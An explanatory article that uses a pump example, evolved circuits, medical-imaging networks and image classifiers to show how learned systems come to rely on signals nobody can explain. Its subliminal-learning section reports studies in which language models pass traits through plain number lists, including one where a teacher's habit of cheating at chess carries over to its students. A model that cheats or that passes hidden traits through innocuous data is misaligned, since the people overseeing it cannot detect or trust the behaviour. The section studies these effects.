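# Learned controllers that rely on unexplained signals: telling information from noise

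## What would justify relying on a signal

A learned controller, or agent, is a program that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, using a rule learned from rewards or examples rather than written by a person. Learned controllers include programs that play games, steer robots and vehicles, or regulate machinery, and language models that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Training strengthens the use of any input that went along with success, including inputs that the designers never meant to matter and cannot explain. Some of those inputs carry real information about the task, some accompanied success only during training, and some are noise. All of them can look alike in the training data, so a controller's good results with an input are weak evidence about which kind it is or whether it will keep helping.

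### A pump with an unlabelled channel

An electric pump refills the water tower that supplies a small town. Once a minute, a controller sets the pump to off, slow or fast. It receives three numbers: the pressure at the foot of the tower, which rises and falls with the water level; the time on a clock; and the voltage on an undocumented terminal that somebody connected years ago. These numbers are the observation, the speed setting is the action, and the rule for choosing the action from the observation is the policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds an internal state that the agent updates with each new observation, so that a policy can also depend on earlier readings. The tower, the pipes and the townspeople make up the environment. The controller receives only partial information about it, since none of the three numbers shows how many taps are open.

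A signal is any part of the controller's input that varies and could influence its actions. The voltage is an unexplained signal if it influences the pump but people cannot say what it indicates or why it helps.

Engineers could train this controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward of, say, one point for every minute in which the pressure stays inside a target band, minus the cost of electricity. The controller tries different speeds, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards choices that earn more reward over the long run. Engineers could also use imitation learning, which needs no reward. They would fit a policy to a log of what an experienced operator saw and did, so that it reproduces the operator's choices. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary classification, with the observation as input and the operator's action as the correct label.

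Neither method requires anyone to know what the voltage is. Suppose high voltage coincided in the training data with heavy demand for water, which is when the pump has to run fast. A policy that speeds up the pump at high voltage will score well, so training will tend to produce it.

After training, the engineers leave the pump to the finished policy. Conditions can then differ from those in training because the world changes, as when the town builds a school or somebody moves the control cabinet. The controller can also change the conditions itself. Murphy points out that a cloned policy with a low error on the situations the expert met may have a large error on the situations it brings about when it runs. For example, the operator never let the tower get nearly empty, so the log doesn't show what to do when that happens. A copy that pumps a little too slowly all day will nearly empty the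 tower by evening.

### Four origins of the same pattern

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use "correlation" broadly, for any observed relationship in which a change in one variable tends to coincide with a change in another. Two events A and B are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent: p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that in such cases either A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier third factor causes both, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020). His principle concerns true probabilities, so a correlation in a finite log could also be due to chance. For the pump, the terminal might therefore be connected to any of several quite different things.

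The unexplained signal might come from a flow meter in the pipe that leads out of the tower. Demand would then change the voltage directly, some minutes before the pressure fell noticeably, so the signal would carry relevant information and the controller would be right to use it.

The voltage might be high whenever the cooling fan in the control cabinet runs. Hot weather switches the fan on and also leads people to water their gardens. Heat is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. In an invented example, one hour in five is hot. The fan runs in 90% of hot hours and 10% of the rest, demand is heavy in 80% of hot hours and 20% of the rest, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The voltage is then high in 26% of all hours and demand is heavy in 32%. Both happen together in 16%, nearly twice the 8.3% expected if they were unrelated.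 Demand is heavy 62% of the time when the voltage is high and only 22% when it is low. Yet within the hot hours, demand is heavy 80% of the time whether or not the fan runs. In Reichenbach's term, heat "screens off" the fan from the demand. The standard illustration is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the mercury and brings on the storm, and the storm is just as likely to come if the barometer sticks.

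A third candidate is a sensor on the pump's motor whose voltage rises when the pump runs fast. The operator used to leave the pump at one speed for half an hour at a time, so when the voltage was high, the setting a minute later was almost always "fast". An imitator can therefore reproduce nearly the whole log by keeping the pump at its present speed. That rule worked in the log because a person with some knowledge of the town had chosen the speed. Once the imitator is in control, nobody makes that choice, and a pump that starts the day slow stays slow while the tower drains. The voltage is an effect of the controller's own actions, like the dashboard brake light in a self-driving car that has learned to brake when the light is on.

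The terminal may instead lead to a loose wire that picks up electrical hum, and the high readings happened to fall in busy hours while the log was running. The wire is then a distractor, a part of the observation irrelevant to the task, whose readings matched success by chance. Luck can also affect the rewards. Murphy describes methods that learn from recorded runs by imitating what happened in the high-scoring ones. These methods can fail badly in random environments because a run may have scored high by luck.

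The way people collect data can produce or distort any of these patterns. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Suppose the loose wire also feeds an alarm that sounds when the voltage is high and demand is light, and the engineers delete all alarm hours from the log as faulty. Every high voltage left in the log then coincides with heavy demand. Collecting more data and filtering it the same way would only make this false pattern seem more reliable.

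The engineers can tell the candidates apart by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside, for example at random, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. They could open fire hydrants at times chosen by coin toss, put a heater in the cabinet, or set the pump speed by dice roll, each time holding the other conditions steady.

| What the terminal is connected to | Hydrants opened at random | Cabinet heated at random | Pump speed set at random |
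|---|---|---|---|
| Flow meter | voltage follows | no change | no change |
| Cooling fan | no change | voltage follows | no change |
| Motor sensor | no change | no change | voltage follows |
| Loose wire | no change | no change | no change |

If overwriting the voltage with random numbers changes the pump's behaviour, the controller relies on the channel, but this doesn't show whether it should. Even if the voltage came from a real flow meter, faking the reading would not change the demand.

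For a controller, a correlation is most usefully called spurious if it is present in the training data but does not hold once the circumstances producing it change. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, illustrate this with a rooster that crows before every sunrise. A listener who relies on the crowing does well until moving somewhere without roosters, where the sun rises without any crowing. In statistics, a "spurious correlation" is one without a direct causal link. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), for example, defines it as a relationship that is coincidental or confounded by an external variable. This definition is too strict for a controller, as Bell and Wang's example of tides and moonlight shows. The phase of the moon governs both, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a person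 could still predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

### Unexplained does not mean noise

Nobody in the town knows what the terminal is, but that doesn't affect whether its voltage carries information. If the wire runs to a flow meter, the controller has better information about demand than the operator ever had. Similarly, an electronic circuit designed by artificial evolution once worked by picking up radio waves before its makers knew it was a receiver.

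A signal can also be fully explained and still be useless to a controller. An electrician may trace the terminal to the loose wire, identify the hum as coming from the mains and account for every change in the voltage, but none of this makes the signal useful for running a pump.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a related distinction in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), an article about features that image-recognition networks use and people cannot perceive. Buckner separates features that predict reliably from those that do not, then divides the reliable ones by whether humans can make sense of them. Some of those that humans cannot make sense of are real patterns beyond human perception, and others are artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.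 The Doppler effect is an artefact in this sense. A naive listener wrongly concludes that a passing train's horn changes its note, but a weather forecaster who understands the effect can use it to measure how fast something is approaching.

The pump could have artefacts too. For example, the electronics of its pressure gauge might overshoot, so that after any sudden change the reading swings past the true value before it settles. The overshoot is good evidence that the pressure has just changed suddenly, so a controller can justifiably use it to detect such changes. But an engineer would be wrong to read the peak as the true pressure.

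People disagree about such signals partly because they apply different standards. Bell and Wang find that machine-learning researchers object to a correlation on any of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. A flow meter that no operator ever looked at fails the human-use standard but may meet the other three, and human use is the wrong standard for deciding whether the pump should use the meter.

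### Three checks

An interpretation of the voltage, such as "it measures how much water the town is drawing", is justified only if the association is stronger than chance would explain, the association holds where the controller will be used, and the stated meaning is correct.

Whether something exceeds chance depends on a null, the result to expect if there were nothing to find. Suppose the engineers look at 20 surges in demand, on 20 separate days, and find the voltage high at 15 of them. Their null is that the voltage is high half the time, whatever the town is doing. Under that null, the probability of finding it high at 15 or more of the 20 surges is about 2%, which is the p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association by Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), explains that a p-value is in general the probability, under a specified statistical model,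 of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

The 2% is the frequency of a data pattern under an assumed model, not the probability that the voltage is noise. Greenland, Senn, Rothman and colleagues (2016) also stress this distinction in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The p-value would still be 2% even if the electrician had already found the loose wire and we knew the voltage was noise. A small p-value can also come from a small effect. With three years of minute-by-minute records, a channel that shifted the chance of heavy demand from 32.0% to 32.3% could produce a tiny p-value and still be useless for controlling the pump.

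Searching through many signals makes it more likely that a useless one will look good by chance. If the cabinet had 50 terminals, all of them loose wires, we would expect about one to score at least 15 out of 20, and the chance that at least one did so would be around 65%. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that p-values become essentially uninterpretable when people run many analyses and report only the successes. A training algorithm with 50 inputs carries out this kind of search, and the finished policy contains no list of the inputs that failed. The fair null is therefore the best score among 50 useless channels, which is much higher than the score expected from one.

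A signal can easily meet that standard and still fail in use. The cooling fan would pass on ten summers of data, then fail when the town moves the cabinet into an air-conditioned building. The motor sensor would pass even more convincingly, since it matches the operator's log almost perfectly, but it fails on the first day that the controller chooses the speeds instead of the operator, even if nothing else in the town changes. Volodin and colleagues construct a small environment in which this dependence on who is acting is exact. Two hidden states look the same to the agent, and its previous action determines which of them it is in. What tends to follow the shared observation therefore varies with how often the agent took each action, so two agents with different habits would collect data with different correlations, however long they went on.

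A claim that a signal is stable always needs to name the conditions under which it holds. Bell and Wang argue that no correlation holds under every possible condition, so requiring unlimited generality would make every correlation spurious, yet researchers rarely specify which conditions they mean. Even the flow meter stops being informative if a plumber reroutes the pipe. Relying on the fan is acceptable as long as the cabinet stays where it is and hot weather keeps sending people into their gardens.

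Suppose the voltage keeps predicting demand better than chance year after year and the pump runs well, but the engineers have wrongly labeled the terminal "flow meter". The label doesn't affect the pump, but it may mislead the engineers. They compare the supposed flow with the customers' water meters and find that demand was not heavy in 38% of the high-voltage hours. They conclude that the main is leaking and dig up the street. Later, somebody insulates the cabinet to protect the electronics, which would be harmless if the terminal were connected to a flow meter, and the pump starts to miss the afternoon peak.

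## Signals that work although nobody can explain them

The pump and its undocumented terminal are invented, but engineers have built real circuits that depended on something nobody had connected on purpose. Circuits are good first examples because an engineer can unplug nearby equipment or swap parts to find out which signal a device was using. Trained neural networks are harder to analyze, and some of the signals they use remain unexplained after years of work.

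### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

The engineer Paul Layzell wanted to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Oscillators usually keep time by letting a capacitor discharge through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell tried to avoid them by using a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly tests candidate designs and varies the best ones to produce new candidates.

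Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe the set-up. Ten transistors sat on a board of electronic switches, about 1,500 of them according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003). Each setting of the switches wired the transistors together differently. The program tried every candidate on the physical board, gave it five milliseconds to settle, took 20 measurements over the next two milliseconds and calculated a score. It then bred the next generation from the settings of the better candidates. The score was

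a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength (amplitude) of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, f_target the desired 25 kHz, and k a constant. The long term is largest when the frequency is exactly 25 kHz and does not waver. Below 60 Hz a circuit earned only a, because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz and Layzell didn't want to reward a circuit for picking up the hum.

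Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so a rule that rewarded only oscillation gave the program nothing to select. Layzell therefore rewarded amplitude separately, even when the output was noise, to get the process started.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how these circuits keep time. They simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

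Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency kept changing. They seemed to be amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks printed on the circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so the faint voltages on the tracks did not drain away.

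The researchers confirmed the high resistance by holding a hand close to the circuit. The output voltage rose and stayed up, then fell if the person was earthed. This is good evidence that the input was sensitive, but the evidence that the signal came from the computers is weaker, because the paper reports no trial with them switched off.

Layzell had excluded the one stray signal he had thought of, the mains hum. A programmer who simulates a circuit has to decide in advance which outside influences to include, so a simulated version could not have picked up the radio waves. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask grew iron threads between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate and rewarded useful growth with more current. After about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from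 a 100 Hz one.

Other circuits came to depend on the laboratory's equipment. In earlier experiments, Layzell found some that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. They had been using the oscilloscope as a path to zero volts, and a simulated circuit worked with a resistor in its place.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. But when the researchers set up such a circuit again, it ran whether the iron was on or off. It failed if they changed the order in which they set the switches. It apparently depended on a starting condition, such as a leftover electric charge, that arose only from one sequence of switching.

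An earlier circuit by Adrian Thompson did what its designer wanted, whereas Layzell's accidental receivers satisfied only the scoring rule. Thompson evolved his circuit on a small corner of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz input from a 10 kHz one, without the timers or resistor-capacitor pairs that a conventional design would need. Its timing relied on a subtle physical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that made the circuit's internal delays vary with the input frequency.

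### Recorded race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. Their three main collections of chest X-rays each covered between 53,000 and 91,000 patients.

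Accuracy here is the area under the curve, or AUC. For a network that identifies Black patients, this is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from the other groups. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks trained on other kinds of image reached 0.81 for mammograms and 0.96 for chest CT scans.

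Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which show bone, left the networks' AUC at 0.96 in one collection. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A ninth of the image was usually enough, just as a small subset of pixels is enough for some classifiers of ordinary photographs. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which suggests that disease may matter more than the other figures imply. The team could not isolate any feature that explained the performance.

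Later researchers partly explained how models predict race from X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite one study in which the number of pixels at each grey level, without any information about shapes, was enough to predict race. Another found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a good deal. Part of the signal may therefore come from how hospitals take X-rays rather than from patients' bodies.

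A network can also appear to recognise race when it is recognising something else, such as sex. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks did this poorly, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. The researchers then varied the share of men in each racial group of the training data. With the sexes balanced, the AUC for telling White from non-White patients was 0.57. It rose to about 0.84, the level that networks reached when predicting sex, as the training set approached one in which all the White patients were men and all the others women. Duffy and colleagues do not claim that the same explanation holds for X-rays, where predictions of race are much more accurate and carry over between hospitals.

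A network may encode a patient's race without using it to diagnose disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They took six networks not trained to predict race and found that a simple classifier could read it from their internal activity with an average AUC of 0.83. They then subtracted the part of the activity from which a linear formula could predict race, and retrained the diagnostic step on what was left. The AUC for diagnosis fell by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much. The subtraction did not remove all information about race, because a more flexible classifier could still read it from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91. The result therefore limits only how much the diagnoses depend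 linearly on race, and the diagnostic networks may use some of the information that remains.

Trying to delete the signal can also remove useful information. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs. On images from a second hospital, this lowered the AUC for reading race from a diagnostic network (0.623 to 0.593), with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696.

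### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A model can also pick up unexplained signals from its training examples. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with freely available models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They then asked the student about its favourite animal. When the animal was the wolf and the model's standard instructions were in place, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

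The teacher model's fondness for wolves slightly changes which numbers it generates. Much of the trait's transfer to a student model trained on those numbers comes from the few positions where teachers with different traits would generate different numbers. When researchers left these positions out of the training, most of the transfer disappeared, according to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

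In some models, the frequencies of the numbers carry much of the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. They then took lists from a model without the trait and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. Students trained on these lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

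*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's preferences for certain numbers and for wolves to a single shift in its internal activity. The instruction to prefer wolves pushes the teacher's activity in a roughly constant direction, which affects its answers about animals and, incidentally, its choice of numbers. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers acquires a similar shift, so its answers about animals change too.

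Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on the teacher. They first kept the instruction but removed the direction while the teacher wrote its lists, and the lists passed on almost none of the trait. The lists did pass on the trait when they added the direction and left out the instruction.

This account also explains why the effect is strongest between copies of one model, since the same concept corresponds to a different direction in another model. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models too, but it was much weaker. Among students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, and 0.8 points when the two had started from different random weights and been trained on text in a different order.

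More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game and trained students only on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the same model without that training. In another experiment, the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. Its student, trained on unrelated words, accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next words. A student that saw only the words learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function.

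The lists therefore contain information about the teacher, although a person who reads them sees only numbers. It is less certain what the student learns from them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when a teacher loves owls, a student that mentions owls more often may have picked up the preference or just the concept of an owl.

### Features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. For example, a photograph still looks like a dog, but the network labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these errors come from "non-robust features", which are patterns in ordinary images that predict the correct label well but that people find incomprehensible and small changes can destroy.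 A common view had been that the errors came from noise the network memorised during training.

Researchers altered images so that a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled a cat. In one version of the experiment, they chose the wrong labels at random, so that the alteration helped predict a picture's label but its visible contents did not. New networks trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs well above chance. The alterations that produced the label "cat" must therefore have contained something also present in photographs of real cats.

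In a second version, the wrong label depended on the original class, so that all the dogs might be labelled as cats. A network could then do well in training by learning that things shaped like dogs are called cats, which would make it fail on real photographs. The new networks still learned the invisible features. The team also made a training set with the non-robust features removed. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises the result, networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images, so the removed features had been useful.

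Cameron Buckner, who wrote that summary, argues that such features may be usable artefacts rather than real patterns that human eyes miss. They could be by-products of how networks process images, as lens flare is a by-product of how cameras collect light. Nothing in the scene has the shape of the flare, but the flare is good evidence of where the sun was. Finding the same feature in several networks doesn't settle the matter, because networks that work in similar ways could share an artefact. Buckner therefore wants a theory of artefacts for deep learning that would explain how particular distortions arise.

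The main objection to Buckner's argument is that some adversarial examples contain no predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of network weights. Such a bug carries no information about cats or cameras, so a controller cannot use it. This limits Buckner's argument but doesn't refute it, because the relabelling experiment still shows that many alterations carry predictive features, though it cannot show that all of them do.

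People may also be better at seeing these features than the theory implies. Buckner describes a study in which volunteers guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did much better than chance on most of the images. Some of what looks like alien perception may be a resemblance that people notice when asked to look for it.

### When the unnoticed condition ends

The owners of a device that relies on an unexplained signal may not know which conditions it needs, and those conditions can be narrow. Layzell's working oscillators were accurate to 1%, but replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, so a repair with the correct spare part could have broken them.

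Nief and colleagues found a similar weakness in the transfer of traits. Their students were trained with the model's standard opening instruction, which names the model and its maker. When the researchers deleted that instruction before asking about animals, the best result for wolves fell from 50.4% to 13.1%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. The acquired preference depended largely on the presence of the model's name, which is unrelated to wolves or numbers.

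How the student learns also matters, although researchers disagree about how much. Nief and colleagues found transfer when they trained a small add-on and left the model's original weights unchanged, but not when they retrained all the weights. They concluded that the effect is a fragile product of the add-on method. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained transfer while retraining all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the add-on is not always necessary.

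Hospitals face the same difficulty with diagnostic networks because scanners, settings and patients differ from one hospital to the next. Haoran Zhang, a lead author of a later study of bias in such networks, recommends in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that people train models on their own data whenever they have enough. Training conditions are then more likely to match those in use, but this doesn't reveal what the network relies on, so a new scanner could still cause problems.

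Designers can avoid some of these failures by restricting what a system can use. Bird and Layzell note that constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand but would also give up the advantages of unconventional design. With ordinary timing components and well-separated parts, Layzell's oscillator would probably have survived a change of transistors, but it would have needed the capacitors he was trying to eliminate.

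## Overinterpretation: confident decisions from inputs that mean nothing to people

Layzell could test whether a circuit depended on a soldering iron by unplugging it. Researchers can similarly test an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, by covering parts of the picture and seeing whether its answer changes. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) covered 95% of each picture. The networks still gave confident and mostly correct answers from scattered pixels that meant almost nothing to people.

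Carter and colleagues define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in regions of a picture where people can find no relevant feature. The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses.

Overfitting, in which a network memorises accidental details of its training pictures, shows up as poor accuracy on new ones. Overinterpretation does not, because the patterns the network relies on also appear in the test pictures. An adversarial example requires somebody to alter the picture, whereas in overinterpretation the visible pixels keep their original values. A network may also use a shortcut that, unlike the patterns in overinterpretation, people would recognise if they saw the important pixels. One network detected skin cancer partly by the rulers that dermatologists had placed in the photograph when they already suspected cancer.

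### Finding the pixels that suffice

The search method comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defined a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that is enough on its own for the model to reach the same decision. Let f(x) be the network's confidence in its chosen class for a picture x, and let τ be a threshold such as 0.99. For a set of pixels S, x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S masked (replaced by its average value across the dataset). The set is sufficient if f(x_S) ≥ τ.

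There are too many possible sets of pixels to try them all, so the program starts with the whole picture and removes pixels one at a time. It masks each visible pixel in turn, notes the confidence and puts the pixel back. It then masks the pixel whose removal left the confidence highest, and repeats the process until nothing is visible. Finally, it restores pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

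This invented example uses five patches instead of thousands of pixels. With the whole picture visible, the network's confidence that it shows a ship is 0.97, and the threshold is 0.90. Each number is the confidence after masking one more patch.

| Patches still visible | Mask hull | Mask sail | Mask sky | Mask water | Mask corner | Masked for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | sail |
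| hull, sky, water, corner | 0.88 | – | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | hull |
| sky, water, corner | – | – | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.60 | water |
| sky, corner | – | – | 0.70 | – | 0.55 | sky |
| corner | – | – | – | – | 0.10 | corner |

The program now restores the corner, which gives a confidence of 0.70, and then the sky, which brings it to 0.94. The patch of sky and the corner are therefore enough to produce the label "ship". The confidence had already dipped to 0.88 in the second round, and a program that stopped there would have kept four patches.

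Neither remaining patch can be dropped, but a smaller subset might exist elsewhere. For example, the hull alone might have given 0.92, and the program would have missed it because it never showed the network the hull alone. The full method looks for such alternatives by hiding the first subset and searching the rest of the picture. For CIFAR-10, one of their two picture collections, Carter and colleagues found only one subset per picture. Each subset is enough for the network to reach its decision, but other subsets, including sensible ones, may also be enough.

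The original search is too slow for large pictures. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels (89,401 in total), it would run the network about 4 billion times. The faster version calculates a gradient, which estimates in one pass how the confidence would change if each pixel were masked slightly more. It masks the 100 pixels with the most favourable estimates, recalculates and continues. Because these are estimates, the subset may be larger than necessary, but the program always checks that it reaches the threshold.

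### What the networks could do with 5% of a picture

CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships and birds. Carter and colleagues tested three networks on it, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. At a 99% confidence threshold, the average sufficient subset was 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or about two dozen pixels. Overconfidence explained little of this small size, because ResNet18's subsets still averaged only 3.5% after the researchers corrected its confidence to match its accuracy more closely.

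In every test picture, they also kept only the last 5% of pixels left by the search, about 51 pixels, and blanked out the rest. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of whole pictures. With a random 5% of pixels, it scored 10%, the same as guessing. All three networks were slightly more confident on the pixels chosen by the search than on whole pictures, which is less surprising given that the search selects pixels that keep confidence high.

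Four volunteers tried to classify 100 pictures that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They got 19% right when 5% of the pixels were visible, 40% when 30% were visible and 68% when half were visible. People score about 94% on whole pictures. The comparison may be unfair to the volunteers because the pixels were chosen to suit the networks. The volunteers' lack of practice with masked pictures is a weaker objection, since the networks had no practice with them either.

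On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a network called Inception v3 needed on average 9.1% of the picture to stay at least 90% confident. The chosen pixels followed the plate and the table for a pizza, and lay in the sky for a traffic light. For a giant panda, they included bamboo. People can recognise that shortcut, so not every example fits the definition of overinterpretation.

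Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the chosen pixels clustered along the borders, although the object is often near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The search method may be partly responsible, since the gradient-based version also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search produced different maps. The clustering also doesn't mean that the border alone is enough to identify the class. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) masked the central 95% of ImageNet pictures, and the networks they tested could no longer name the class from the thin frame that remained.

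### The trouble with masked pictures

A picture with 95% of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training set, so a network's answer to it may reveal little about how the network handles whole pictures. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 started to answer "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", apparently because of the black squares. With a quarter of the picture gone, its answers were largely unrelated to its answers to the intact pictures. Training the network on pictures with missing patches greatly reduced the problem.

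Carter and colleagues dealt with this by training new networks on the remnants alone. These networks were 92.5% to 95.0% accurate on remnants of CIFAR-10 test pictures, close to the accuracy of networks trained and tested on whole pictures. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54%. The original results were therefore not just due to the masked pictures being unlike the pictures used in training.

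But retraining also has a weakness, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class. If the search always kept pixels on the left for ships and on the right for birds, a new network could tell them apart without using any colours. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full pictures. Their masks came from other ways of ranking pixels, so the figure may not apply to sufficient subsets.

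The results of Carter and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their experiments. Their search preserves the first network's answer, whether right or wrong. If the chosen pixels convey that answer, a new network should be about as accurate as the one that chose them, whatever its own design. This is roughly what the accuracies show:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on whole pictures | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
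|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

ResNet20 scores 92.5% when trained and tested on whole pictures, but 94.9% on the twentieth of each picture's pixels that ResNet18 chose. Those pixels cannot contain more information about the pictured object than the whole picture does, so the improvement probably comes from ResNet18's selection. Training a network on the positions of the chosen pixels alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much of the accuracy depends on that selection.

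The ImageNet result is less striking than it first looks because networks trained on random pixels also did well. A new Inception v3 trained on the chosen 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole pictures and 64.5% for a network trained on a random 10%. With five guesses per picture, the network trained on random pixels did slightly better than the one trained on chosen pixels, 85.4% to 83.7%. A random tenth of such a picture is nearly 9,000 pixels spread over the whole scene, so these networks may have been using ordinary shapes and colours.

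### In what sense is the network wrong?

Carter and colleagues accept that the patterns are valid statistical signals in the benchmarks. A network trained to name the classes in CIFAR-10 is working correctly when it uses whatever predicts them. But a person who sees 95% accuracy and concludes that the network recognises ships by their shape may be mistaken. Under the three checks for the pump's voltage, the association easily exceeds chance, but the stated meaning may be wrong.

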